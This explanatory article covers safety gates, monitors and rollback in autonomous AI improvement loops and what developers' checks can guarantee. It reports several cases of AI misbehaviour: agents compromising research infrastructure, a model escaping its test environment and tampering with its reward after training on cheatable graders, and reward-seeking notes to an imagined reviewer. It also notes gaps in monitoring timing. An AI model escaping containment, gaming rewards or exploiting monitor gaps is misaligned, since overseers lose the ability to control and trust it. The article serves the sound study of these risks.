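# Safety gates in autonomous AI improvement pipelines: what they can and cannot guarantee

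## What is an autonomous improvement loop, and where do its safety gates sit?

An autonomous improvement loop is a process in which AI systems repeatedly propose changes to an AI system, build them, test them, and accept or reject them. Each round starts from the last accepted version, so an accepted change can become part of the systems that make and judge the next one. Safety gates are checks inside the loop that block a change until it meets some condition.

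In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one. Jürgen Schmidhuber later described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) notes that engineers now routinely run parts of such an improvement loop by having models revise their own outputs, train on data they generated, and rewrite the software around them.

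The *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced models, distinguishes two terms that people often conflate. "AI R&D automation" means the growing delegation of AI research work to AI systems, while "recursive self-improvement" usually means the full automation of that work, with no need for human intervention. No developer has disclosed a leading system that runs the whole loop that way. Claims about safety gates therefore rest on theorems, small loops built for research, and developers' accounts of their own partly automated work.

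### One round of the loop

A hypothetical coding agent too often abandons long jobs halfway. A round of the improvement loop starts with logs of failed sessions and a table of test scores from the previous round. A proposer model reads these and suggests a fix, such as requiring the agent to write its plan to a file and reread it every twenty steps. This stage produces only a short description of the fix and a reason to expect it to help.

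Another agent, the builder, turns the description into a candidate change, in this case a few edited lines in the instructions and memory code of the agent being improved. If the proposer had instead asked for more practice on long jobs, the builder would assemble a dataset and write a training script, and a training run would use them to produce new weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. Either way, the next stage receives a modified version of the system.

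Next, in the testing stage, the evaluator (the tests, graders and metrics used for the decision) scores both versions on the same jobs. The new version might finish 61% of jobs, compared with 54% for the old one, and try to open forbidden files no more often. At the acceptance stage, a person or a program compares these figures with a threshold. The figures leave out the proposer's reasons, the builder's shortcuts and any behavior that no test measured, and the decision can hardly be better than the figures it is based on.

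An accepted change becomes the new baseline. In the deployment stage, it is used by customers or, inside a laboratory, by researchers and other agents. The observation stage collects logs, complaints and incidents, which go to the proposer for the next round. If the changed system is a coding agent that also helps to write proposals or grade tests, the change affects those stages too, and a flaw missed in one round can weaken the checks in later rounds.

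Real research is less orderly than this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes the company's own use of agents, borrows a scheme from the research group Epoch AI with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The scheme has no separate phase for acceptance, which fits most naturally under "decide" because that phase covers what to continue as well as what to work on.

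### What a loop can change

Chen and colleagues sort 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves. The largest group, 393 papers, covers improvement during deployment. This includes changes to the harness (the prompts, memory, skills, tools and rules that determine what a model sees and can do). Another 340 papers cover training, where a system generates data or rewards that update its own weights. A further 318 cover improvements to the evaluator, 139 cover improvements to the research process itself, and 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

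These targets differ in how easily anyone can check a change. A harness edit is mostly text or code, so a reviewer can read it line by line. The agent can read it too, which is why Chen and colleagues regard harness self-modification as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. Harness edits also accumulate, because a new skill or memory rule stays until someone removes it, whereas a revised answer disappears with the session. Training code and training data are readable too, though a dataset may hold more examples than any team will read.

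Changes to a model's weights are hard to check because nobody can yet reliably predict their effects by comparing the weights before and after. A gate on weights therefore has to rely on how the model behaves in tests, though that reliance may lessen a little. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators claimed that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had worked out from the weights alone that another model played the video game Pong. They also claimed that Astra had fixed a known bug in a small language model by editing its weights, raising that model's score on a popular math test sixfold. The examples were fairly simple and the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. If the skill grows, it will help inspectors, but it will also give proposers a way to change weights without a training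 run.

The evaluator is the most delicate target because it defines what counts as better. Chen and colleagues call an evaluator a "verifier" only if it has a soundness guarantee, as a proof checker does, and call a learned or prompted evaluator without one a "judge". They rank signals from formal verifiers down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, and report that self-improvement has been strongest where the signal was strongest. Training on self-generated data works in code and mathematics, where a machine can check answers, and degrades elsewhere. For the weakest signal, they cite Huang and colleagues, who found that language models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse.

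Chen and colleagues call the process bounded self-refinement while the evaluator stays fixed and outside the system. Once the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, there is no fixed reference point, and they call the process open-ended recursive self-improvement. The difference matters for a safety gate because a passing score in round 50 can mean what it meant in round 1 only if the test has not changed. They acknowledge that their scheme leaves out sequence. A system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator, then its research method fills three separate cells of their grid, and the grid doesn't show that one system went through all three.

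### Gates, monitors and rollback

A safety gate accepts or rejects a candidate change before the change takes effect. It can err by accepting an unsafe change or rejecting a safe and useful one, and making it stricter usually means rejecting more good ones. A monitor watches a process that is already running and can raise an alarm or stop it. Rollback restores an earlier accepted version after somebody notices a problem, but it cannot undo what the bad version has already done, such as sending data outside the company.

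Both kinds of check can sit at any stage of the round:

| Stage | What a gate there can do | What a monitor there can watch |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Refuse changes to protected parts, such as the evaluator | The proposer's stated reasoning |
| Building | Require review of the edited code or data | The agent's commands and network traffic |
| Training | Withhold permission to start the run | Signs that the model is cheating on its tasks |
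| Testing | Reject results from a faulty test | Attempts to detect or tamper with the test |
| Acceptance | Demand a score, a proof or a signature | Drift of accepted versions away from the first one |
| Deployment | Limit release to a few users at first | Behavior in real use |
| Observation | Filter what data may enter the next round | The rate of incidents |

A gate at the acceptance step checks only the finished change, but the agents that write the code and run the experiments can do damage while they work, even if the change is later rejected. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US policy research organization, point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that such agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems.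 A gate on finished models would not have helped OpenAI on 20 July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the container service it used for training.

### Who closes the loop

Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loop closure by who validates an improvement. With a person in the loop, somebody reviews each change, as when a programmer reads an AI assistant's code before merging it. With a person on the loop, an automatic signal, such as a test suite or a reward model, scores the changes, while people audit outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review.

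In the coding-agent example, an engineer who reads every edited rule is in the loop. An engineer who lets forty edits accumulate overnight and studies the results before releasing anything is on the loop. If the results go only to the next proposer and the edits take effect automatically, the loop is closed.

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers keep a person on the loop. Closed loops are rare for every kind of target, and Chen and colleagues consider the safety stakes highest when a closed loop rewrites its own evaluator. These findings are rough and describe only published research. The papers were sampled through search queries, a single annotator classified them and made the corrections, and 74% of them appeared in 2026. The sample includes industrial practice only where companies publish it, so it misses the most advanced work. "Auditing outcomes" can also mean anything from studying every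 transcript to glancing at a final score.

The volume of changes pushes developers away from reviewing each one. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AISI's leaders warned in a letter to the British prime minister, also dated 30 November 2026, that if models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia. Errors that those systems miss, they warned, could affect later generations of models.

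### Four meanings of "guarantee"

A claim that a gate guarantees safety can rest on a mathematical proof. A program checks that a change meets a stated specification, such as that new code never opens a network connection. If the proof's assumptions hold, the result has no error rate. But the proof applies to a model of the system, so even a valid proof doesn't rule out harm if the operating system behaves differently from its description or the specification omits something important.

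Tests give a weaker guarantee, a statistical bound. Suppose a candidate completes 300 independent trials with no unsafe acts. If the true rate of unsafe acts were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. More clean trials lower this bound but never bring it to zero. The bound applies to real use only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when tested.

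Unlike a proof or a bound, a record that staff followed a procedure describes what people did rather than the system itself, but it is easy to mistake for evidence about the system. Anthropic, for example, ran a survey of model use and cited the results in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's section on automated research and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Among other things, it objected to the sample size, the survey's framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

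Developers also offer promises to act. OpenAI says that it will respond to unacceptable safety risks, "including by slowing or stopping our development or deployment" of systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. It did so after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Anthropic attaches a condition: it would slow or pause if its global competitors verifiably did the same, according to an Associated Press report, the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*

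A promise like OpenAI's depends on the company recognizing when to act, since OpenAI itself judges which risks are unacceptable. The promise's scope also matters. On 7 August OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on Astra, and in the following week computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of the freed capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total computing for the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analyzed hardly changed.

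### How far developers have gone

AISI reports that agents at AI companies now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects AI systems propose and test ideas of their own. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Sarma and colleagues similarly report that several leading developers say AI generates most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. In Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, says that companies are using AI in more parts of their research process but do not ask a model to go and improve itself. She adds that companies say this use of AI speeds up the work, which many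 people inside them believe and many outside doubt.

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to the Los Angeles Times, "led" means that Claude does most of a task from start to finish after one general instruction, with people supervising. It does not mean that Claude chose the task, or that a quarter of Anthropic's research ran in a closed loop.

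OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Agents do much of the building and running in OpenAI's improvement loop, while people still make most of the decisions. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Over the preceding six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the coding agents' output.

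Inc. Russia reports newer numbers from AISI's letter of 30 November. The average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 may count something slightly different, so comparing it with the newer figure does not give a reliable trend. At Anthropic, AI plays a substantial part in more than 90% of research work, but the company has not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

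Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers' own measurements, a weakness AISI acknowledges in its letter. The figures also measure activity more than progress. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these figures because the work agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI performs, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements began with an AI system's idea. The last measure would best show how closed the loop is.

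Outside researchers at METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years, and they estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could come from greater use of AI in research and development, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Anthropic's amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares in the United States, warns that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to a passage quoted in thezvi's newsletter *AI #193*. AISI's letter, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, says that the prospect of recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in ...". The institute does not claim to know when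 or by how much progress will speed up. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow it, and so could the models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own.

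## Which gates do AI developers run, and what do they claim for them?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that names dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do as its models approach them. The companies mostly apply these frameworks to whole models. In the summer of 2026, after their models broke into outside computer systems during tests, OpenAI and Anthropic added checks on training runs, test environments and internal agents. These checks matter more for an improvement loop, because the loop can run many rounds before any public release. Almost all public information about them comes from the companies themselves.

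| Check | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | Where it applies | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards for Critical models | Signs that a model may reach the Critical level in cybersecurity | Hacking benchmarks, expert assessments, alignment tests | OpenAI | Development and release | Test results |
| OpenAI: monitoring of agents | Training or testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model | The model's internal activity, reasoning and actions | Software raises the alert; staff pause the run | Training, testing and, for Astra, all use of tools | Promise to act |
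| Anthropic: certification of training environments | A repaired environment is due to enter a training run | Automated review, with human rulings on flagged cases | Anthropic's reviewers | Training | Procedure |
| Anthropic: live blocking | A model probes or tries to leave its test environment | A classifier's reading of the attempted action | The classifier, which then alerts a person | Internal hacking tests and higher-risk training | Detection, with no stated error rate |
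| Anthropic: risk report | Every three to six months | Capability and alignment tests, safeguards in place | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Released models and the riskiest internal ones | Procedure |
| Google DeepMind: safety case | A plan for broad deployment | A documented argument that the model is safe enough | An internal governance body | Broad deployment | Procedure |

None of the companies offers a mathematical proof for these checks, most of which rest on a procedure or a promise.

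### What sets the stricter rules in motion

OpenAI sorts models by capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can on its own find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

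OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for placing Astra at that level, which no earlier model had reached. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system.

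OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August, when by its own account it could not yet rule the level out. It confirmed the level on 1 September, so waiting for confirmation would have meant 25 more days of development under weaker controls.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold aimed at improvement loops themselves. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For this test, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automated research explains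 much of the doubling, and the trend must point to still greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years of progress in one, and progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years of progress in one would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

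In the July version, Anthropic also ruled on a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace, perhaps because chips were scarce, but AI agents did enough research to keep it level. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because a level trend suggests continued steady progress rather than runaway acceleration. This is a defensible definition of acceleration, but it has a drawback as a trigger for safety measures, because a loop could do most of a laboratory's research without setting it off. A separate threshold, for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives wide access to sensitive assets, covers part of this gap.

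Anthropic admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed an older version of the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work.

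Google DeepMind builds its rules around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update added Tracked Capability Levels, raised a security standard, and merged the rules on misaligned models with those on automated machine-learning research. The merger suits improvement loops, where a misaligned model would have the most influence over its successors. Google DeepMind (2025) describes running early-warning tests, then a wider assessment, and then explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable. During ordinary development, it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

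### What must pass before training goes on

Reinforcement learning trains models in environments, which are practice tasks with a grader that awards points. A flawed grader can teach a model to cheat, so each new environment is a candidate change that needs a gate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that by the spring, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on every one that the automated review flagged.

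In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, made environments conform to an agreed specification, and required staff to re-certify every repaired environment before it could enter another training run. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from graders a model could fool to tasks that didn't work.

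Of all the checks the companies describe, this one is the closest to a safety gate inside an improvement loop, but it let some flawed training environments through. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The automated review missed other flawed environments. The 10% figure counts only what the review caught. Anthropic gives no estimate of what it missed, which is needed to calculate the false acceptance rate.

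An experiment in the same post suggests that this gate matters a great deal, because a faulty grader can harm safety as well as quality. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's released models. The test exaggerates the ordinary case, because a normal training run mixes a few flawed environments with many sound ones, and because another language model simulated the systems under attack. Anthropic also doubts that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

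Anthropic has also used rollback during training. In February it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, restarted from a version saved before the habit appeared, and changed the training environments.

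Anthropic also found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Monitors read the chain of thought for signs of trouble, and the company tries to avoid training on it because doing so may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. A handful of misconfigurations caused the error, and Anthropic has since added technical barriers to prevent a repeat.

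OpenAI's training gate applies to whole runs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards and gathered that evidence. The run restarted on 28 August, after what OpenAI describes as new safety and security requirements, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI doesn't say in that post or the one about the restart how much evidence was enough, so an outsider can't tell whether the run met a standard set in advance or one decided along the way.

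The August isolation requirements are more concrete. Model-written code must run in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and the riskiest work must stay cut off from the internet. OpenAI says it designed the network so that a single breach is not enough to reach the internet or other internal systems. It applies the strictest version of the requirements to Astra and to all cybersecurity work. At the time of the post, many Astra jobs were still waiting for their environments to meet the new standard.

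The claim about a single breach concerns the structure of a system rather than the behavior of a model, so a claim of this kind might one day be proved. For now, OpenAI supports it with engineering and simulated attacks, and it wants its own models to carry out those attacks continuously. It expects models to do most security work soon, including defense against other models. The strength of the gate would then depend partly on the kind of system it is meant to contain.

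### Who can stop a running agent

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. If something looks wrong, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system looks for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern.

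OpenAI sends its highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams when a critical security boundary has likely been breached. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The rule rightly calls for a pause when there is doubt, but it relies on staff rather than software to carry out the pause. If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first detected it, and an agent that has found a way out can do a good deal in that time.

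For its riskiest tests, Anthropic uses a faster mechanism, a classifier that detects when a model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic runs a similar classifier in its higher-risk training environments, modified so that training does not reward the model for evading it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns points, so if a block costs the model points, training may favor honest work, but it may equally favor misbehavior that the classifier misses.

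For most other internal use of its agents, Anthropic relies on offline monitoring, which reviews records after the fact. These reviews can inform the next round of a loop but can't prevent damage in the current one. The company also runs its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or under live classifiers, and it uses software to review changes to infrastructure code before they merge.

Both companies widened their monitoring because it had gaps. OpenAI had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Anthropic had mostly checked a sample of its test transcripts afterwards, and says this missed some evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or higher uses tools, and for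 all of Astra's tool use.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. It uses similar monitoring on customers' use of Astra, where the software automatically stops suspicious activity, and warns that this may sometimes also stop long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Neither company's summer post gives the share of dangerous actions that its monitors miss, which is needed to turn a monitoring policy into a statistical bound.

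### Who decides that a model is safe enough

One way to weigh all the evidence before deploying a model is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, Google DeepMind requires an internal governance body to approve a documented safety case before any of its models goes into broad deployment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* assesses the April update favorably overall, but describes its governance section as thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

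Anthropic uses risk reports, which cover released models and some internal ones. An internal model is covered if it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did, and any model that runs large-scale, fully autonomous research is always covered. Each report describes the threats, test results and safeguards, and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the scaling policy, decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

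The reports cover more of a model's internal use than a release test does, but they are too slow to act as a gate on single changes. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. A loop that accepted forty edits a night would accept 3,600 over 90 nights, all between one report and the next. For an internal model that clearly exceeds the risks already analyzed, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion, but the model may already be in use by then. Anthropic also commits either to keep its practices in line with what a report describes or to track and report the deviations, so a safeguard described in a report may not stay in place.

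OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Part of its evidence comes from a test with decoys, which gives a model very hard hacking tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. An outsider would need the number of trials to calculate a statistical upper bound on Astra's attack rate, but OpenAI discusses only rates in its text.

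OpenAI also reports results from jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one prompt in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI puts separate classifiers behind the model to catch such cases.

Both companies have had models pass their tests and then misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in its summer incidents.

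### When a developer will stop

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic argued that a careful developer that paused alone would let developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

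Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models past the research threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own protections match theirs.

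That does not cover a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, which is the case that led to the rewrite. In such a race, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. It also expects that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, is harsher and says that Anthropic broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. GovAI's point about honesty is fair, but the gate is still weaker, because a finding that safeguards are inadequate used to be decisive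 on its own and now has to be combined with a judgment about competitors.

The companies' written commitments do not fully predict what they do. An April 2026 clarification states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it chooses, and after the July incidents it stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI. Both pauses covered only part of the companies' training. Anthropic had also frozen its training environments in April, before it knew of any of the incidents, which is some evidence that it will accept delay without being forced to by public embarrassment.

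### Checks from outside

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review, but they apply only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and its public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company.

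Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and it may withhold information from them only when the law requires it or when necessary to protect its legal rights. Reviewers can disagree publicly, but they cannot block anything.

About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic says this review covers compliance, "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the company wrote every required report on time without finding out whether any model was safe.

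METR's investigation of the summer incidents goes deeper. According to Anthropic, an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks lets METR see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are permitted to share confidential information. With this kind of access, an investigator could test a company's account of its own safeguards, but METR got it only after the harm had occurred and by agreement with the company it is investigating.

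The law adds some duties that a company cannot drop by rewriting its policy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Its coverage of improvement loops is limited, because OpenAI says its processes apply to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI says that its voluntary Preparedness Framework goes further than the law requires.

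OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for stronger outside authority than they now face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and state laws until Congress acts. Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision under the same policy.

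## What does passing a gate show about a single change?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their gates omit the false acceptance rate, the share of unsafe changes that a gate lets through. Without it, nobody can calculate how likely a change that passed is to be safe. The calculation also requires the true acceptance rate (the share of safe and useful changes that get through) and the base rate (the share of all candidate changes that are unsafe).

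The chance that an accepted change is safe depends on the proposer as well as the gate. Suppose a proposer produces 1,000 candidate changes, of which 50 are unsafe and the rest are safe and useful. A gate that accepts 10% of the unsafe changes and 80% of the others will accept 5 unsafe changes and 760 safe ones, so about one accepted change in 150 is unsafe. If a worse proposer produces 500 unsafe candidates out of 1,000, the same gate accepts 50 unsafe changes and 400 safe ones, so one accepted change in nine is unsafe.

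### How much a clean test run proves

A developer seldom knows these rates and usually has only a record of test runs. The earlier calculation for 300 clean trials extends to any number of runs. If a changed agent commits an unsafe act with probability *p* in each independent run, the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which *n* clean runs would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This matches the earlier limit of 1% for 300 runs. At that harm rate, an agent doing 1,000 jobs a day would commit about ten unsafe acts daily. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs, which is expensive when a single run lasts hours.

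The runs also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but they give little evidence about a 31st task.

More testing has a price of its own under a rule that rejects any candidate with a single unsafe act. The chance of passing depends on the candidate's true harm rate:

| True harm rate | Chance of passing 300 runs | Chance of passing 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% |
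| 0.1% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 5% | almost 0 |

If the developer considers a harm rate of 0.1% acceptable, the shorter test wrongly rejects about a quarter of the candidates at that rate, and the longer test rejects 95% of them. Allowing one unsafe act would mean rejecting fewer good candidates, but the tester would then need about 475 runs instead of 300 to support the same 1% limit.

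### What safeguards cost in missed improvements

A gate normally leaves no record of how its rejected candidates would have turned out. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides that record for a small research loop in which agents learn to trade in a simulated market. The market combines public trading data with generated price paths. After each trading episode, the agent gets feedback and may revise its skill document, a set of written instructions it carries into later episodes. The underlying model and tools stay fixed.

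The benchmark contains 1,800 sequences of tasks, each with five opportunities to update. At each opportunity in the gate experiment, the agent proposed candidate documents, and an acceptance rule either saved one or kept the current version. The researchers then tested every candidate, including the rejected ones, on episodes that had played no part in the choice. They compared an open rule with a safeguarded one, which required a candidate to improve on the current version and limited how much it could lose on earlier cases.

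| Measure | Open rule | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better candidates missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Share of the available gain achieved | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Accepted updates that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between the gate's test and unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

"Harmful" here means that the trading score fell on unseen episodes, so the experiment is about quality rather than danger. The safeguards halved the harmful updates, but the agreement rate stayed near 56%, so the gate was no better at predicting how a candidate would perform. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards worked mainly by accepting fewer updates. Agents with safeguards still ended up with higher average scores on unseen episodes, especially when conditions differed from those in training.

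One update shows how a strict gate can go wrong. The market had just changed so that an old trading rule no longer held. The gate rejected any candidate that did worse on a quarter or more of the validation cases, and all four candidates failed. One raised the score on the new task by 12.1 points but did worse on an earlier task. Another had the best average but lost 8.9 points on the new task. The gate's criterion counted the overdue removal of an outdated skill the same as the loss of a useful one, so a safety fix that deliberately changes old behavior could also fail.

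### How luck passes for improvement

Many improvement loops use a simpler, "greedy" rule that keeps any candidate that scores higher than the current version. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, explain why this rule overstates progress. A score on a small test depends partly on luck, so picking the highest of several scores tends to favor lucky candidates as well as good ones.

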